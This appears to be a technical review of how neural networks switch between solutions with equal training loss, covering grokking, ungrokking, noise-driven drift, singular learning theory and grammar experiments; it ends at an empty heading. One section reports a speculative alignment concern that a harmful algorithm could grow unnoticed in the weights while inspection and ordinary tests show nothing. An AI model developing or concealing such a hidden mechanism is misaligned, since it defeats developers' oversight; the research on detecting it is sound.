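Suppose, for illustration, that the memorising circuit requires 0.25 units of squared norm per example to reach a logit of 10 on every training example, and that the general circuit requires 500 units in total to do the same.

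| Training examples | Memorising circuit | General circuit | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 500 | Memorising |
| 2,000 | 500 | 500 | Neither |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | General |

The two circuits' squared parameter norms are equal when $0.25D = 500$, which gives $D = 2{,}000$ examples. Varma and colleagues call this the *critical dataset size*, $D_{\text{crit}}$. Weight decay multiplies both squared norms by the same factor, $\alpha/2$, so changing its strength should not change $D_{\text{crit}}$, although it may change how long the replacement takes.

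To measure the parameter norm each circuit needs, they trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. Random labels forced some networks to memorise, since there was no rule to find. Large training sets produced networks in which over 95% of the logits' size came from the trigonometric computation. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between seeds, so $D_{\text{crit}}$ differs from run to run.

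The amount of training data needed to generalize also depends on the size of the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained networks of several widths on the same addition task. A network of width 64 reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

The delay appears only under some conditions. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The second result does not prove that 20% is below the critical dataset size, because networks trained on close to that size can take millions of epochs to generalise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. In its experiments, the range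 of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus increased, and for moduli 193, 197 and 199 no model size showed a delay in all ten seeds.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the replacement depends on the circuits' relative efficiency, it should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training on a small subset. They predicted that if the subset was below the critical size, the memorising circuit would take over again, and called this *ungrokking*.

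As predicted, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to almost zero around a threshold subset size. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided, which fits the argument that $D_{\text{crit}}$ does not depend on $\alpha$. The same pattern appeared on other tasks.

Ungrokking resembles *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns from new examples. Here, the network lost a working general mechanism just because training continued on less data. The smaller set contained no new examples, the network already answered all of it correctly, and nothing in it contradicted the general rule.

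Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, and training might settle on a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues called this *semi-grokking*, which their theory allowed but did not require. They looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six runs clearly ended at intermediate test accuracy, and the example they show ended at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

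Six runs out of 200 is thin evidence for a stable halfway state. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. Huang and colleagues report intermediate accuracy over a range of about 1,000 training pairs for every model size, but those figures are averages over 11 seeds and could also be intermediate because some seeds generalise and others do not. There is stronger evidence that a network can spend a very long time between the two mechanisms than that it can stay there permanently.

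### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues used none in the division experiment, to show how late generalisation can begin. But when Nanda and colleagues turned weight decay off, their network did not grok. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests it never formed the trigonometric circuit. Dropout could replace weight decay in their experiments, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

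*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a reason for such failures. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. Once the right answer's logit is large enough, the wrong answers no longer affect its computed probability. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example stops contributing to learning. The paper calls this *Softmax Collapse*, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. Higher numerical precision, or a more stable version of the function, produced grokking without regularisation (weight decay or similar constraints) in settings that had not shown it before. On this view, weight decay helps partly by keeping logits small enough for training to continue.

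*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reports a compatible result in a simplified model, where delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay. Adding regularisation can change the delay or prevent the model from reaching a given test score.

Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete because grokking can also happen without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that the two effects add together. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible. The extension is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it. All their confirmed predictions, including ungrokking, come from networks trained with weight decay.

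### Whether each algorithm has its own basin

Researchers often describe training as a descent through a *loss landscape*, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. A *basin* is a low-lying region. In a common picture of grokking, the weights reach the floor of a memorisation basin, drift around there and eventually, by chance, find a path to the basin of the general rule.

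In *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* (2023), Mikhail Samin argues that the modular-addition results contradict this picture. Both circuits improve during the same descent, although the memorising one accounts for nearly all of the visible fall in loss. Samin says the general circuit begins to form at about the start of training. The phases that Nanda and colleagues report support a slightly weaker claim, because the network does not use the final frequencies for the first 1,400 epochs, though that is only a tenth of the way to the end of cleanup.

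Samin suggests that if visible basins do not correspond to algorithms, one plan for AI alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) may fail. The plan is to shape training so that a well-behaved algorithm has a very large basin and the network settles there, even if some badly behaved algorithm would score better. But the badly behaved algorithm could build up slowly in the weights while the well-behaved one still produced the outputs, and researchers inspecting the network might mistake the early stages for noise. Samin calls this speculative. On whether the result generalises, he says "maybe", and he notes that networks in grokking experiments have far more weights than their task requires, which he thinks is not true of large language models.

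Commenters on the post disputed the word "basin". One defined it strictly, as a set of points that all implement the same algorithm, including its intermediate steps. On that definition, the network enters a new basin whenever it gains or loses a piece of circuitry, so it passes through dozens during training and enters the general rule's basin only when grokking is complete. Another commenter cited research in which trained networks shared a basin only if they generalised in similar ways. Someone replied that this research concerned networks joined by a *straight* path of low loss. Curved paths of low loss can join networks with different mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect training to follow a straight path.

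The strict definition is coherent, but it doesn't change the observation that matters for Samin's argument, which is that the later circuit grows while the earlier one still determines the outputs. This happens whether the network crosses one basin or dozens.

The inference from modular addition to a harmful algorithm is weaker. In grokking, the general circuit grew because even an incomplete version helped the network fit the training examples with smaller weights. Samin assumes that the harmful algorithm would achieve a lower loss once complete. But it would build up gradually only if a half-finished version also helped, and the grokking experiments don't show whether it would.

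They do support his worry about detection. Nanda and colleagues calculated the restricted loss from the finished network's frequencies, so they could only do it after training. They also describe a version of the excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies, but using it still requires knowing that the later circuit will be trigonometric. It is less certain how well the tools work on large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

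### What an ordinary test detects

The experiments with many seeds showed that separate runs can end in different solutions. In grokking, a single run can move from one solution to another while its training accuracy stays at 100%. Weight decay keeps the weights changing during this period. The two-input example had no weight decay, so its weights stopped changing as soon as the error reached zero.

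The held-out pairs come from the same random draw as the training pairs, so an ordinary in-distribution test detects the switch to the generalizing circuit as a jump in accuracy from about 1% to nearly 100%. The same test would also detect ungrokking, but a developer who watched only training accuracy would see no sign of either change. Neither training nor held-out accuracy reveals circuit formation, when the network's internal computation changes for thousands of epochs before its held-out answers do.

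In-distribution tests can miss a change of mechanism only if both mechanisms generalise within the training distribution. In *structural grokking*, for example, a surface rule and a structural rule both answer fresh examples correctly. The argument for a critical dataset size does not cover such cases, because it depends on one circuit having to grow with every added example, and neither general rule has to. One rule may still be more efficient than the other, but more data of the same kind would not change which. A related problem arises in networks that grok multi-step reasoning, where success on new combinations of familiar facts need not extend to unfamiliar facts.

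### Grokking in language-model training

Grokking on arithmetic also depends on reusing a small dataset many times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers and gave it fresh random sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. When they repeated the same 700 sums throughout training, the network grokked. Developers usually pretrain large language models on each piece of text about once, which is closer to training on fresh sums, so studies of grokking in language models have to redefine the term.

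Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text, and the lag varied between domains. The model memorised different groups of text at different times, with longer lags for the harder, later groups, so there was no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

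Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began answering them consistently correctly. This grouping partly produces the late rise in each group's accuracy, so their plots for matched groups of training texts and questions look more like classic grokking than they should.

Their internal measurements are more relevant to a change of mechanism. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model: each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. After the loss on a text had settled, the model kept changing how it routed that text. Routes for different texts became more alike, and the routing choices in successive layers became more consistent. Unlike the restricted loss in modular addition, these measurements do not identify an old and a new algorithm.

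Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical detail. They sorted the pairs by whether the critical phrase had appeared in a given stretch of the pretraining text. For five grammatical phenomena, the models learned to judge pairs with unseen phrases later than pairs with seen phrases. After the delay, directions in the models' internal activity that represent the grammatical distinction also predicted acceptability better.

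A further experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how memorisation could delay the learning of general rules. They trained networks on modular addition together with a task that could only be memorised. Held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one that learned addition alone. They propose that something similar contributes to abilities that appear only in large language models, which have to store many facts and learn general rules. This remains a hypothesis for language models because the experiment used small networks and artificial tasks.

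## What moves a network between solutions with equal training loss

In the arithmetic experiments, weight decay favoured the general circuit because that circuit could produce the same logits from smaller weights. Even without weight decay, training can change a network that already fits its data. Random noise in the training steps can move the weights along the set of zero-loss solutions. The network can also change late in training, when a small difference in loss between two solutions starts to matter.

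### Drift caused by noise

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, calculates each step from a few examples, so its steps are noisy. A network with two trainable weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show what noise can do:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\,(b\,x_1 + x_2)$$

In training, $x_1$ is always 1, $x_2$ is always 0 and the target is 1. The training output is then $ab$, so every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly. For the disambiguating input (0, 1), the output is $a$.

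| Weights $(a, b)$ | Training output | Output at (0, 1) | $a^2 + b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.25) | 1 | 4 | 16.06 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 4.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Plain gradient descent stops when it reaches the curve $ab = 1$, where the gradient is zero. Now suppose that each training step adds a small random error $\delta$ to the target, equally likely to be positive or negative. This is called *label noise*. With learning rate $\eta$ (which sets the step size) and loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1 - \delta)^2$, one step changes the weights to

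$$a' = a - g\,b, \qquad b' = b - g\,a, \qquad \text{where } g = \eta\,(ab - 1 - \delta).$$

Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$a'^2 - b'^2 = (1 - g^2)(a^2 - b^2).$$

Without label noise, $g$ is zero on the curve, and the difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ stays fixed. With label noise, $g$ equals $-\eta\delta$ on the curve. The change in the difference depends on $g$ only through $g^2$, so every step shrinks the difference whether $\delta$ is positive or negative. The part of the gradient that doesn't come from the noise keeps $ab$ close to 1. A network that starts at (4, 0.25) therefore ends up fluctuating around (1, 1). Its output at (0, 1) falls from 4 to about 1, while its training output stays near 1.

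With a learning rate of 0.01 and label noise of ±0.1, the drift shrinks the difference by about one part in a million per step, so halving the difference takes roughly 700,000 steps. Correcting an error in $ab$ takes at most a few hundred steps. Halving the learning rate makes the drift four times slower.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version of this for squared error. Under SGD with label noise, weights $\theta$ with zero training error are a stable resting point only if, among nearby zero-error weights, they minimise

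$$\text{reg}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_\theta h(x_i, \theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x_i, \theta)$ is the network's output on training example $i$, so the formula measures how strongly the training outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In the example it equals $a^2 + b^2$, which is smallest at (1, 1) among the points on the curve with positive weights. The formula also measures how steeply the loss rises around a solution, so the noise moves the weights towards flatter parts of the zero-loss set.

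Blanc and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to fit a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, the curves fitted every point but varied considerably with the initial weights, and in one run the curve's length settled at about 5.2. In a run with noise, the network first fitted the points and then, much later, shortened its curve to about 4.3. Its outputs between the training points therefore kept changing after it had fitted the points. An ordinary held-out test could detect this change, because new points would fall between the old ones.

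Label noise would have no such effect in the earlier two-input example. The output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is equally sensitive to its weights whatever their values, so no part of the zero-loss line is flatter than another. Blanc and colleagues also found no effect in their type of network when only one layer was trained.

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and to the roughly $1/\eta^2$ steps that the weights need to drift far. They found that the kind of noise affects where the weights go. Label noise lowers the sum of the loss's curvatures across all directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights wander randomly along the zero-loss set while also drifting toward a lower product of the non-zero curvatures.

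Li, Wang and Arora also showed how much the drift can improve generalisation. They studied a model with $d$ possible coefficients, only $\kappa$ of which should be non-zero. SGD with label noise could recover the right coefficients from about $\kappa \ln d$ examples, whereas gradient descent starting from very large weights needed a number proportional to $d$.

Their theorem assumes that the learning rate approaches zero and that the minima form a smooth surface. It doesn't cover jumps between separate basins, and they left momentum and Adam, a widely used optimiser, for future work. The result is also limited because ordinary training usually adds no label noise. If a network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so choosing examples at random no longer adds noise. Blanc and colleagues observed that training without label noise then stops at a solution that depends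 on the initial weights.

They suggest that a similar drift might happen without added noise if the data are hard enough to fit, because training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset with two conflicting copies of each example. Text contains such conflicts to some extent, since the same words can continue in different ways. Drift is therefore plausible in language-model training, but these proofs and experiments don't show that it happens there.

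### Weighing loss against complexity

Drift moves the weights gradually from one zero-loss point to a nearby one. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* can compare solutions that are far apart and have different losses. It concerns Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can compute the same function. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025), a paper on AI alignment, uses the theory to explain why a simple solution can come before a more accurate one.

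A Bayesian learner gives a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$. After $n$ examples with average loss $\ell_n(w)$, it multiplies the prior by $\exp(-n\ell_n(w))$, then rescales the result so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Before rescaling, the total for a region $\mathcal{U}$ around a solution $u$ is

$$Z_n(\mathcal{U}) = \int_{\mathcal{U}} e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

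A region can have a large total because its best solution has a very low loss, or because it contains many settings that are nearly as good as the best. The negative logarithm of the total is the *free energy*. For large $n$,

$$-\log Z_n(\mathcal{U}) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

The number $\lambda(u)$ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of the solution's effective complexity. The second term arises because only weight settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum contribute much to the integral. The volume of these settings shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\log n$. A weight adds ½ to $\lambda$ if the loss rises quadratically as the weight moves away from its best value, and adds nothing if the weight can change freely without affecting the loss.

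This notion of simplicity differs from flatness. On the curve $ab = 1$, $\lambda$ is ½ everywhere, because the data constrain only the product of the weights. The drift towards (1, 1) depends on differences in curvature, which affect only the smaller terms that the free-energy approximation leaves out.

To compare $u$ with another solution $v$ in a region $\mathcal{V}$, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues subtract the free energies. The rescaling cancels, which leaves the logarithm of the odds between the two regions:

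$$\log\frac{Z_n(\mathcal{U})}{Z_n(\mathcal{V})} \approx n\,[\ell_n(v) - \ell_n(u)] + [\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)]\log n$$

A positive result means that $u$'s region is more probable. If the two solutions have exactly the same loss and $u$'s coefficient is lower by 20, the log-odds are $20\log n$, which is about 138 at 1,000 examples and positive for every $n$ above 1. The simpler solution is therefore more probable at every such $n$, and increasingly so as $n$ grows, so the formula gives no reason for a learner ever to be at $v$. If a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with equal loss, something else must have put it at the complex one first. In grokking, for example, the complex solution is memorisation, which is quicker to learn.

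Now suppose that $u$'s loss is higher by 0.01 and its coefficient is still lower by 20. The log-odds become $20\log n - 0.01n$.

| Examples $n$ | Complexity term | Loss term | Log-odds for the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | −10 | 128 |
| 10,000 | 184 | −100 | 84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | −198 | about 0 |
| 30,000 | 206 | −300 | −94 |

The simpler solution remains more probable until $n/\log n$ reaches $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$, at about 19,800 examples. The change is fairly abrupt, since around the crossover about 1,000 more examples shift the odds from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution to 100 to 1 against it. If the loss difference is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the crossover comes at about 248,000 examples. Such a small difference would be easy to miss on a training curve, so this case matters for hidden changes of mechanism even though the losses are not strictly equal.

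The calculation does not carry over directly to SGD, so the figure of 19,800 doesn't predict the training step at which a network would switch. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all possible settings of the weights, whereas SGD follows a single path and can't move to a distant region just because that region has become more probable. To apply the formula to training, researchers treat additional training steps as additional examples, but no theorem justifies this. The formula also describes neighbourhoods of local minima, and a partly trained network may not be near one. Finally, the calculation assumes that the smaller terms cancel, which is least safe when $n$ is small.

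### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested whether training nevertheless follows this pattern. They gave a small Transformer sequences of 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of eight numbers and $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The weights, called the *task*, stayed the same within a sequence but were hidden from the network, which had to predict each $y$ from the earlier pairs. The training tasks came from a fixed set of $M$, and the off-distribution test used new tasks.

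Two methods work well on this problem:

- *Ridge regression*, a standard statistical formula, estimates the task directly from the earlier pairs, so it also works on new tasks.
- The memorising method stores the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the earlier pairs better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but does worse on new tasks.

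As the number of training tasks $M$ grows, the memorising method's advantage in loss shrinks, and its complexity should increase because it has more to store. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that networks will go straight to memorisation when $M$ is small. For intermediate $M$, it predicts that they will first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorisation, and that the switch will come later as $M$ increases.

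This is largely what happened. With 16 to 128 tasks, loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising method. It was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128, out of 150,000 steps. Training used no weight decay and fresh sequences at every step, so neither a penalty on large weights nor repeated examples caused the switch. Because memorisation has the lower loss on the training tasks, a developer who tested only on those tasks would see the change as an improvement.

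Carroll and colleagues then estimated $\lambda$ for the fully trained networks by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rose. As expected, the estimates for memorising networks increased with $M$ and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge phase appeared. Above 32 tasks, the estimates unexpectedly stopped increasing, perhaps because the trained networks implemented the memorising method only incompletely.

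The theory also failed to predict that switching would stop when there were many tasks. With 362 or more tasks, networks approached ridge regression and stayed there, although the formula implies that they should always end up using the more accurate method. The networks may have been too small to store so many tasks, may not have trained for long enough, or may have lost their ability to change late in training. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

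Estimates of $\lambda$ during training were mixed as well. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the estimate rose sharply at about the time of the switch, as expected if a simple solution gives way to a complex one. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weaker or absent, possibly because other changes in the network obscured it. The two methods were also identified from the network's outputs, since nobody found the corresponding circuits in the weights. The results are stronger evidence for a tradeoff between loss and complexity than for this exact formula.

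### Straight and curved paths between mechanisms

A network can move to a simpler or more accurate solution only if training can reach it. Researchers who study *mode connectivity* look for paths between trained networks along which the loss stays low. They often test the straight path first by averaging the two networks' weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each resulting network.

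Whether a loss barrier separates two solutions depends on the path between them. The weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both lie on the curve $ab = 1$ and have zero training loss, but their outputs at (0, 1) are 4 and 0.25. Halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are (2.125, 2.125) and the training output is about 4.5 instead of 1. The straight line therefore crosses a high loss barrier, while training loss stays at zero along the curve.

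*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested straight paths between the weights of the fine-tuned BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues' experiment. It compared the five copies that did best and the five that did worst on HANS pairs with heavy word overlap. MNLI loss tended to stay low along paths within each group but rose along paths between the groups. Grouping all the copies by these rises in loss predicted their HANS accuracy much better than the flatness of each copy's minimum did. This counts against using flatness alone to predict which rule a network follows.

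Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and followed those models during training. Models near the boundary of the group that relied on word overlap sometimes drifted towards the better-generalising group, while those nearer its centre became more firmly part of it. A model's rule may therefore be easier to change early in training than later. But the groups also differed somewhat in in-distribution accuracy, so this isn't a clean comparison of solutions that score equally.

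*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that simple quadratic curves of low loss could join networks with different mechanisms, although the search found no straight low-loss paths between them. It also conjectures that two networks must have different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering their units. But networks with different mechanisms can sometimes be joined by a straight low-loss path. In the two-input example, $y = x_1$ and $y = x_2$ lie on a straight line of zero-loss solutions, yet they give different answers whenever the inputs differ.

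The paper also offers a proof that networks with different mechanisms can be connected, but a commenter on *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* disputed it. The commenter first objected that the earlier work behind the proof assumed there was only one solution, apart from reordered copies of it, so there would be no different mechanisms to connect. The commenter later concluded that a 2019 result also cited in the proof does support the claim, but only for networks in which some layer has two hidden units per training example. Language models have far fewer hidden units relative to their training data. The exchange was informal, and it doesn't affect the quadratic curves found in experiments. However, neither those curves nor the proof shows that SGD would follow such a path.

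### Which direction a swap should take

If two solutions give identical outputs on the training distribution, label noise should move the weights towards flatter solutions, provided a low-loss path leads there. The Bayesian formula instead favours the solution with the lower $\lambda$, which may not be the flatter of the two. Which effect matters more depends on the optimiser and its noise. If the more complex solution has a slightly lower loss, the formula predicts a move from simple to complex late in training. In grokking, the network moves from complex to simple, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their tradeoff does not account for such changes, although the smaller terms in the free energy might.

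Neither theory predicts whether the network will behave as its developers want after the change. Blanc and colleagues' networks moved to simpler curves, while Carroll and colleagues' networks got worse at new tasks as they became more accurate on the training tasks. Flatness and $\lambda$ both depend on the training loss, which contains no information about the right answer to a disambiguating input.

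## Grammar experiments where only unfamiliar sentences reveal the change

In experiments on English grammar, small Transformers learn a task from sentences that fit two general rules. Both rules also give the right answer on new sentences of the same kind, so an in-distribution test cannot detect a switch between them. The networks change their answers on sentences where the two rules give different answers, while their in-distribution scores stay the same.

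### Two rules for forming a question

English forms many yes/no questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front of the sentence. If a sentence contains two auxiliaries, a network needs a rule for choosing between them. The *surface rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *structural rule* moves the main auxiliary, which belongs to the main verb and not to a verb inside a relative clause such as "that do wait". (Researchers usually call these the linear and the hierarchical rule.)

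| Statement | Surface rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The rules differ only when a relative clause comes before the main auxiliary, as in the second row. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard dataset of 100,000 training examples. Half of them pair a statement with its question, and none of these statements has a relative clause attached to its subject. In the other half, the network only has to copy the statement. The copied statements include sentences like the one in the second row, so the network is trained on their form but never on turning them into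 questions.

The off-distribution test consists of 10,000 statements like the one in the second row, and it scores only the first word of the network's question. A network would score 100% by following the structural rule, 0% by following the surface rule, and 25% by guessing among the four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"). A score at either extreme shows which rule the network uses to choose the first word, but the rest of the question may still be wrong. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, note that networks in earlier work typically got none of the complete questions right, while one of their designs averaged 32%.

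A second task, *tense inflection*, works the same way. The network has to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject, the zebra, and gives "smiles". The surface rule makes it agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile". In the training sentences, both nouns are singular or both are plural, so both rules give the same verb form.

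### A switch after the ordinary score has levelled off

Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary Transformers fail these tests, with off-distribution accuracy below 20%. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) blamed this partly on the common practice of stopping training once in-distribution accuracy plateaus. They instead trained for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each network depth.

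Average off-distribution accuracy on question formation rose from under 40%, at the point where earlier researchers would have stopped training, to a little under 90% by the end. On tense inflection, it rose from under 50% to a little under 80% over the same period. Several seeds ended almost perfect. Murty and colleagues called this delayed shift *structural grokking*.

Success also depended on depth. They tried networks with 2 to 10 layers and counted the seeds whose off-distribution accuracy ever passed 80%. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The earlier studies had used one to three layers or twelve, which may be another reason they failed.

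A tree-shaped computation combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. How closely one could approximate the network's own computation was a better indicator of which depth worked best than the size of the weights or how narrowly the network focused its attention, neither of which could identify that depth. But the best-matching trees moved towards correct English grammar in all the networks, including those that failed the test. As with the unused image features, a network can apparently represent sentence structure without using it to choose the auxiliary.

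An average over ten seeds doesn't show what happened within each run. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, plotted individual runs on the original question-formation data. In every run, off-distribution accuracy was 0% soon after the training loss had converged, so all the networks followed the surface rule at that stage. Off-distribution accuracy then began to rise, often unsteadily, while in-distribution accuracy stayed stable throughout. A successful run therefore contains two checkpoints of the same network that have equal in-distribution scores but give opposite answers to disambiguating inputs. Comparisons between separate runs could not provide this evidence.

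### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules inside networks trained on question formation. They used *pruning*, which removes parts of a trained network and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The procedure attached an on/off gate to each of a network's 48 attention heads and trained only the gates, with a penalty for heads that stayed on. The researchers ran it with three different goals:

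1. Fit the ordinary training data.
2. Fit 100 disambiguating examples answered by the structural rule.
3. Fit the training data while getting those disambiguating examples wrong.

They first tried this on a checkpoint from step 15,000, when the full network's off-distribution accuracy was 30%. Pruning on ordinary data removed about 80% of the heads and left a subnetwork that scored 23% off-distribution. Pruning for the second goal left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and pruning for the third left one that scored 0% but had perfect in-distribution accuracy. Different subsets of the network's heads could therefore carry out either rule.

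Checkpoints from every 1,000 steps showed when each subnetwork appeared. Pruning could isolate a subnetwork that followed the surface rule from about step 6,000, or 2% of the way through training, and one that followed the structural rule from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both could usually be found until the end of training, even as the full network moved towards the structural rule. In modular addition, by contrast, training largely removed the memorising circuit during cleanup.

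With 48 gates to set, pruning might assemble a rule that the full network never used as a unit. To test this, Ahuja and colleagues pruned randomly initialised networks and found neither rule. They also added to the training data 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule, and then could not find a surface-rule subnetwork even after trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the surface rule, they found no structural subnetwork. These results are good evidence that ambiguous data lead a network to develop the parts for both rules. It remains unexplained why pruning usually found neither rule in networks with a single head per layer, although the full networks averaged about 70% off-distribution.

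Old mechanisms may also affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs after they have stopped mattering on familiar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes some one-layer parenthesis classifiers that accepted any unfamiliar string starting with an opening parenthesis, following neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, where their accuracy was at least 99%, because it would have misclassified half of the strings they had to reject.

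The paper attributes this behaviour to a circuit that survived from early in training, which the network had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. As evidence, it reports that other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same phase before learning the counting rule, and that the first-symbol rule lasted to the end of training only in networks trained without weight decay. The researchers inferred the circuit from the networks' behaviour and did not locate it in the weights.

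A network's internal activity on familiar sentences can still give some indication of which rule it uses. The same study trained 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seeds. All had perfect in-distribution accuracy, and they split into a surface-rule group and a structural-rule group. In 59 of them, some attention head focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The study's figures imply that about 76% of these 59 networks mostly followed the structural rule off-distribution, compared with about 40% of the rest. Disabling the heads left in-distribution and off-distribution accuracy almost unchanged, so the heads were a sign of the structural rule but apparently not its cause.

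### Why the structural rule gains ground

The question examples alone do not distinguish the two rules, so something else in training must favour the structural one. The training objective is part of the explanation. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, consistently led to high off-distribution accuracy. On question formation it averaged about 75%, with some seeds reaching 100%. Networks trained only on the output usually did worse.

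A sentence such as "My unicorn who does like the dogs does move" suggests why. A network that uses the nearest noun to predict the word after "dogs" would predict "do", but the correct word is "does" because the subject is the unicorn. Using sentence structure therefore helps predict the statement, even though it makes no difference to the first word of any training question. The two solutions may therefore differ in training loss despite their equal scores on the questions.

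Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference in Bayesian terms, as a trade-off between how simple a grammar is and how well it fits the data. Structural grammars usually scored better on this trade-off for the datasets where Transformers learned the structural rule. In a case where a grammar based on word order scored better, the Transformers did not learn the structural rule. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why models learn the structural rule late or why results differ between random seeds.

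Qin and colleagues varied the training data instead. They kept the question examples the same and changed only the sentences that the network had to copy. Some of these were *centre-embedded*, meaning that a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end. The researchers trained networks on each version of the data with 50 random seeds. None of the networks learned the structural rule without centre-embedded sentences to copy, but most did when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. Every network had perfect in-distribution accuracy in both cases.

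The examples that determined how a network formed questions thus came from a different task, in which it formed no questions. A developer who inspected only the question examples could not have predicted the outcome. Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded sentences in the mixture with right-branching ones also made the structural rule much less likely.

### Runs that switch back and forth

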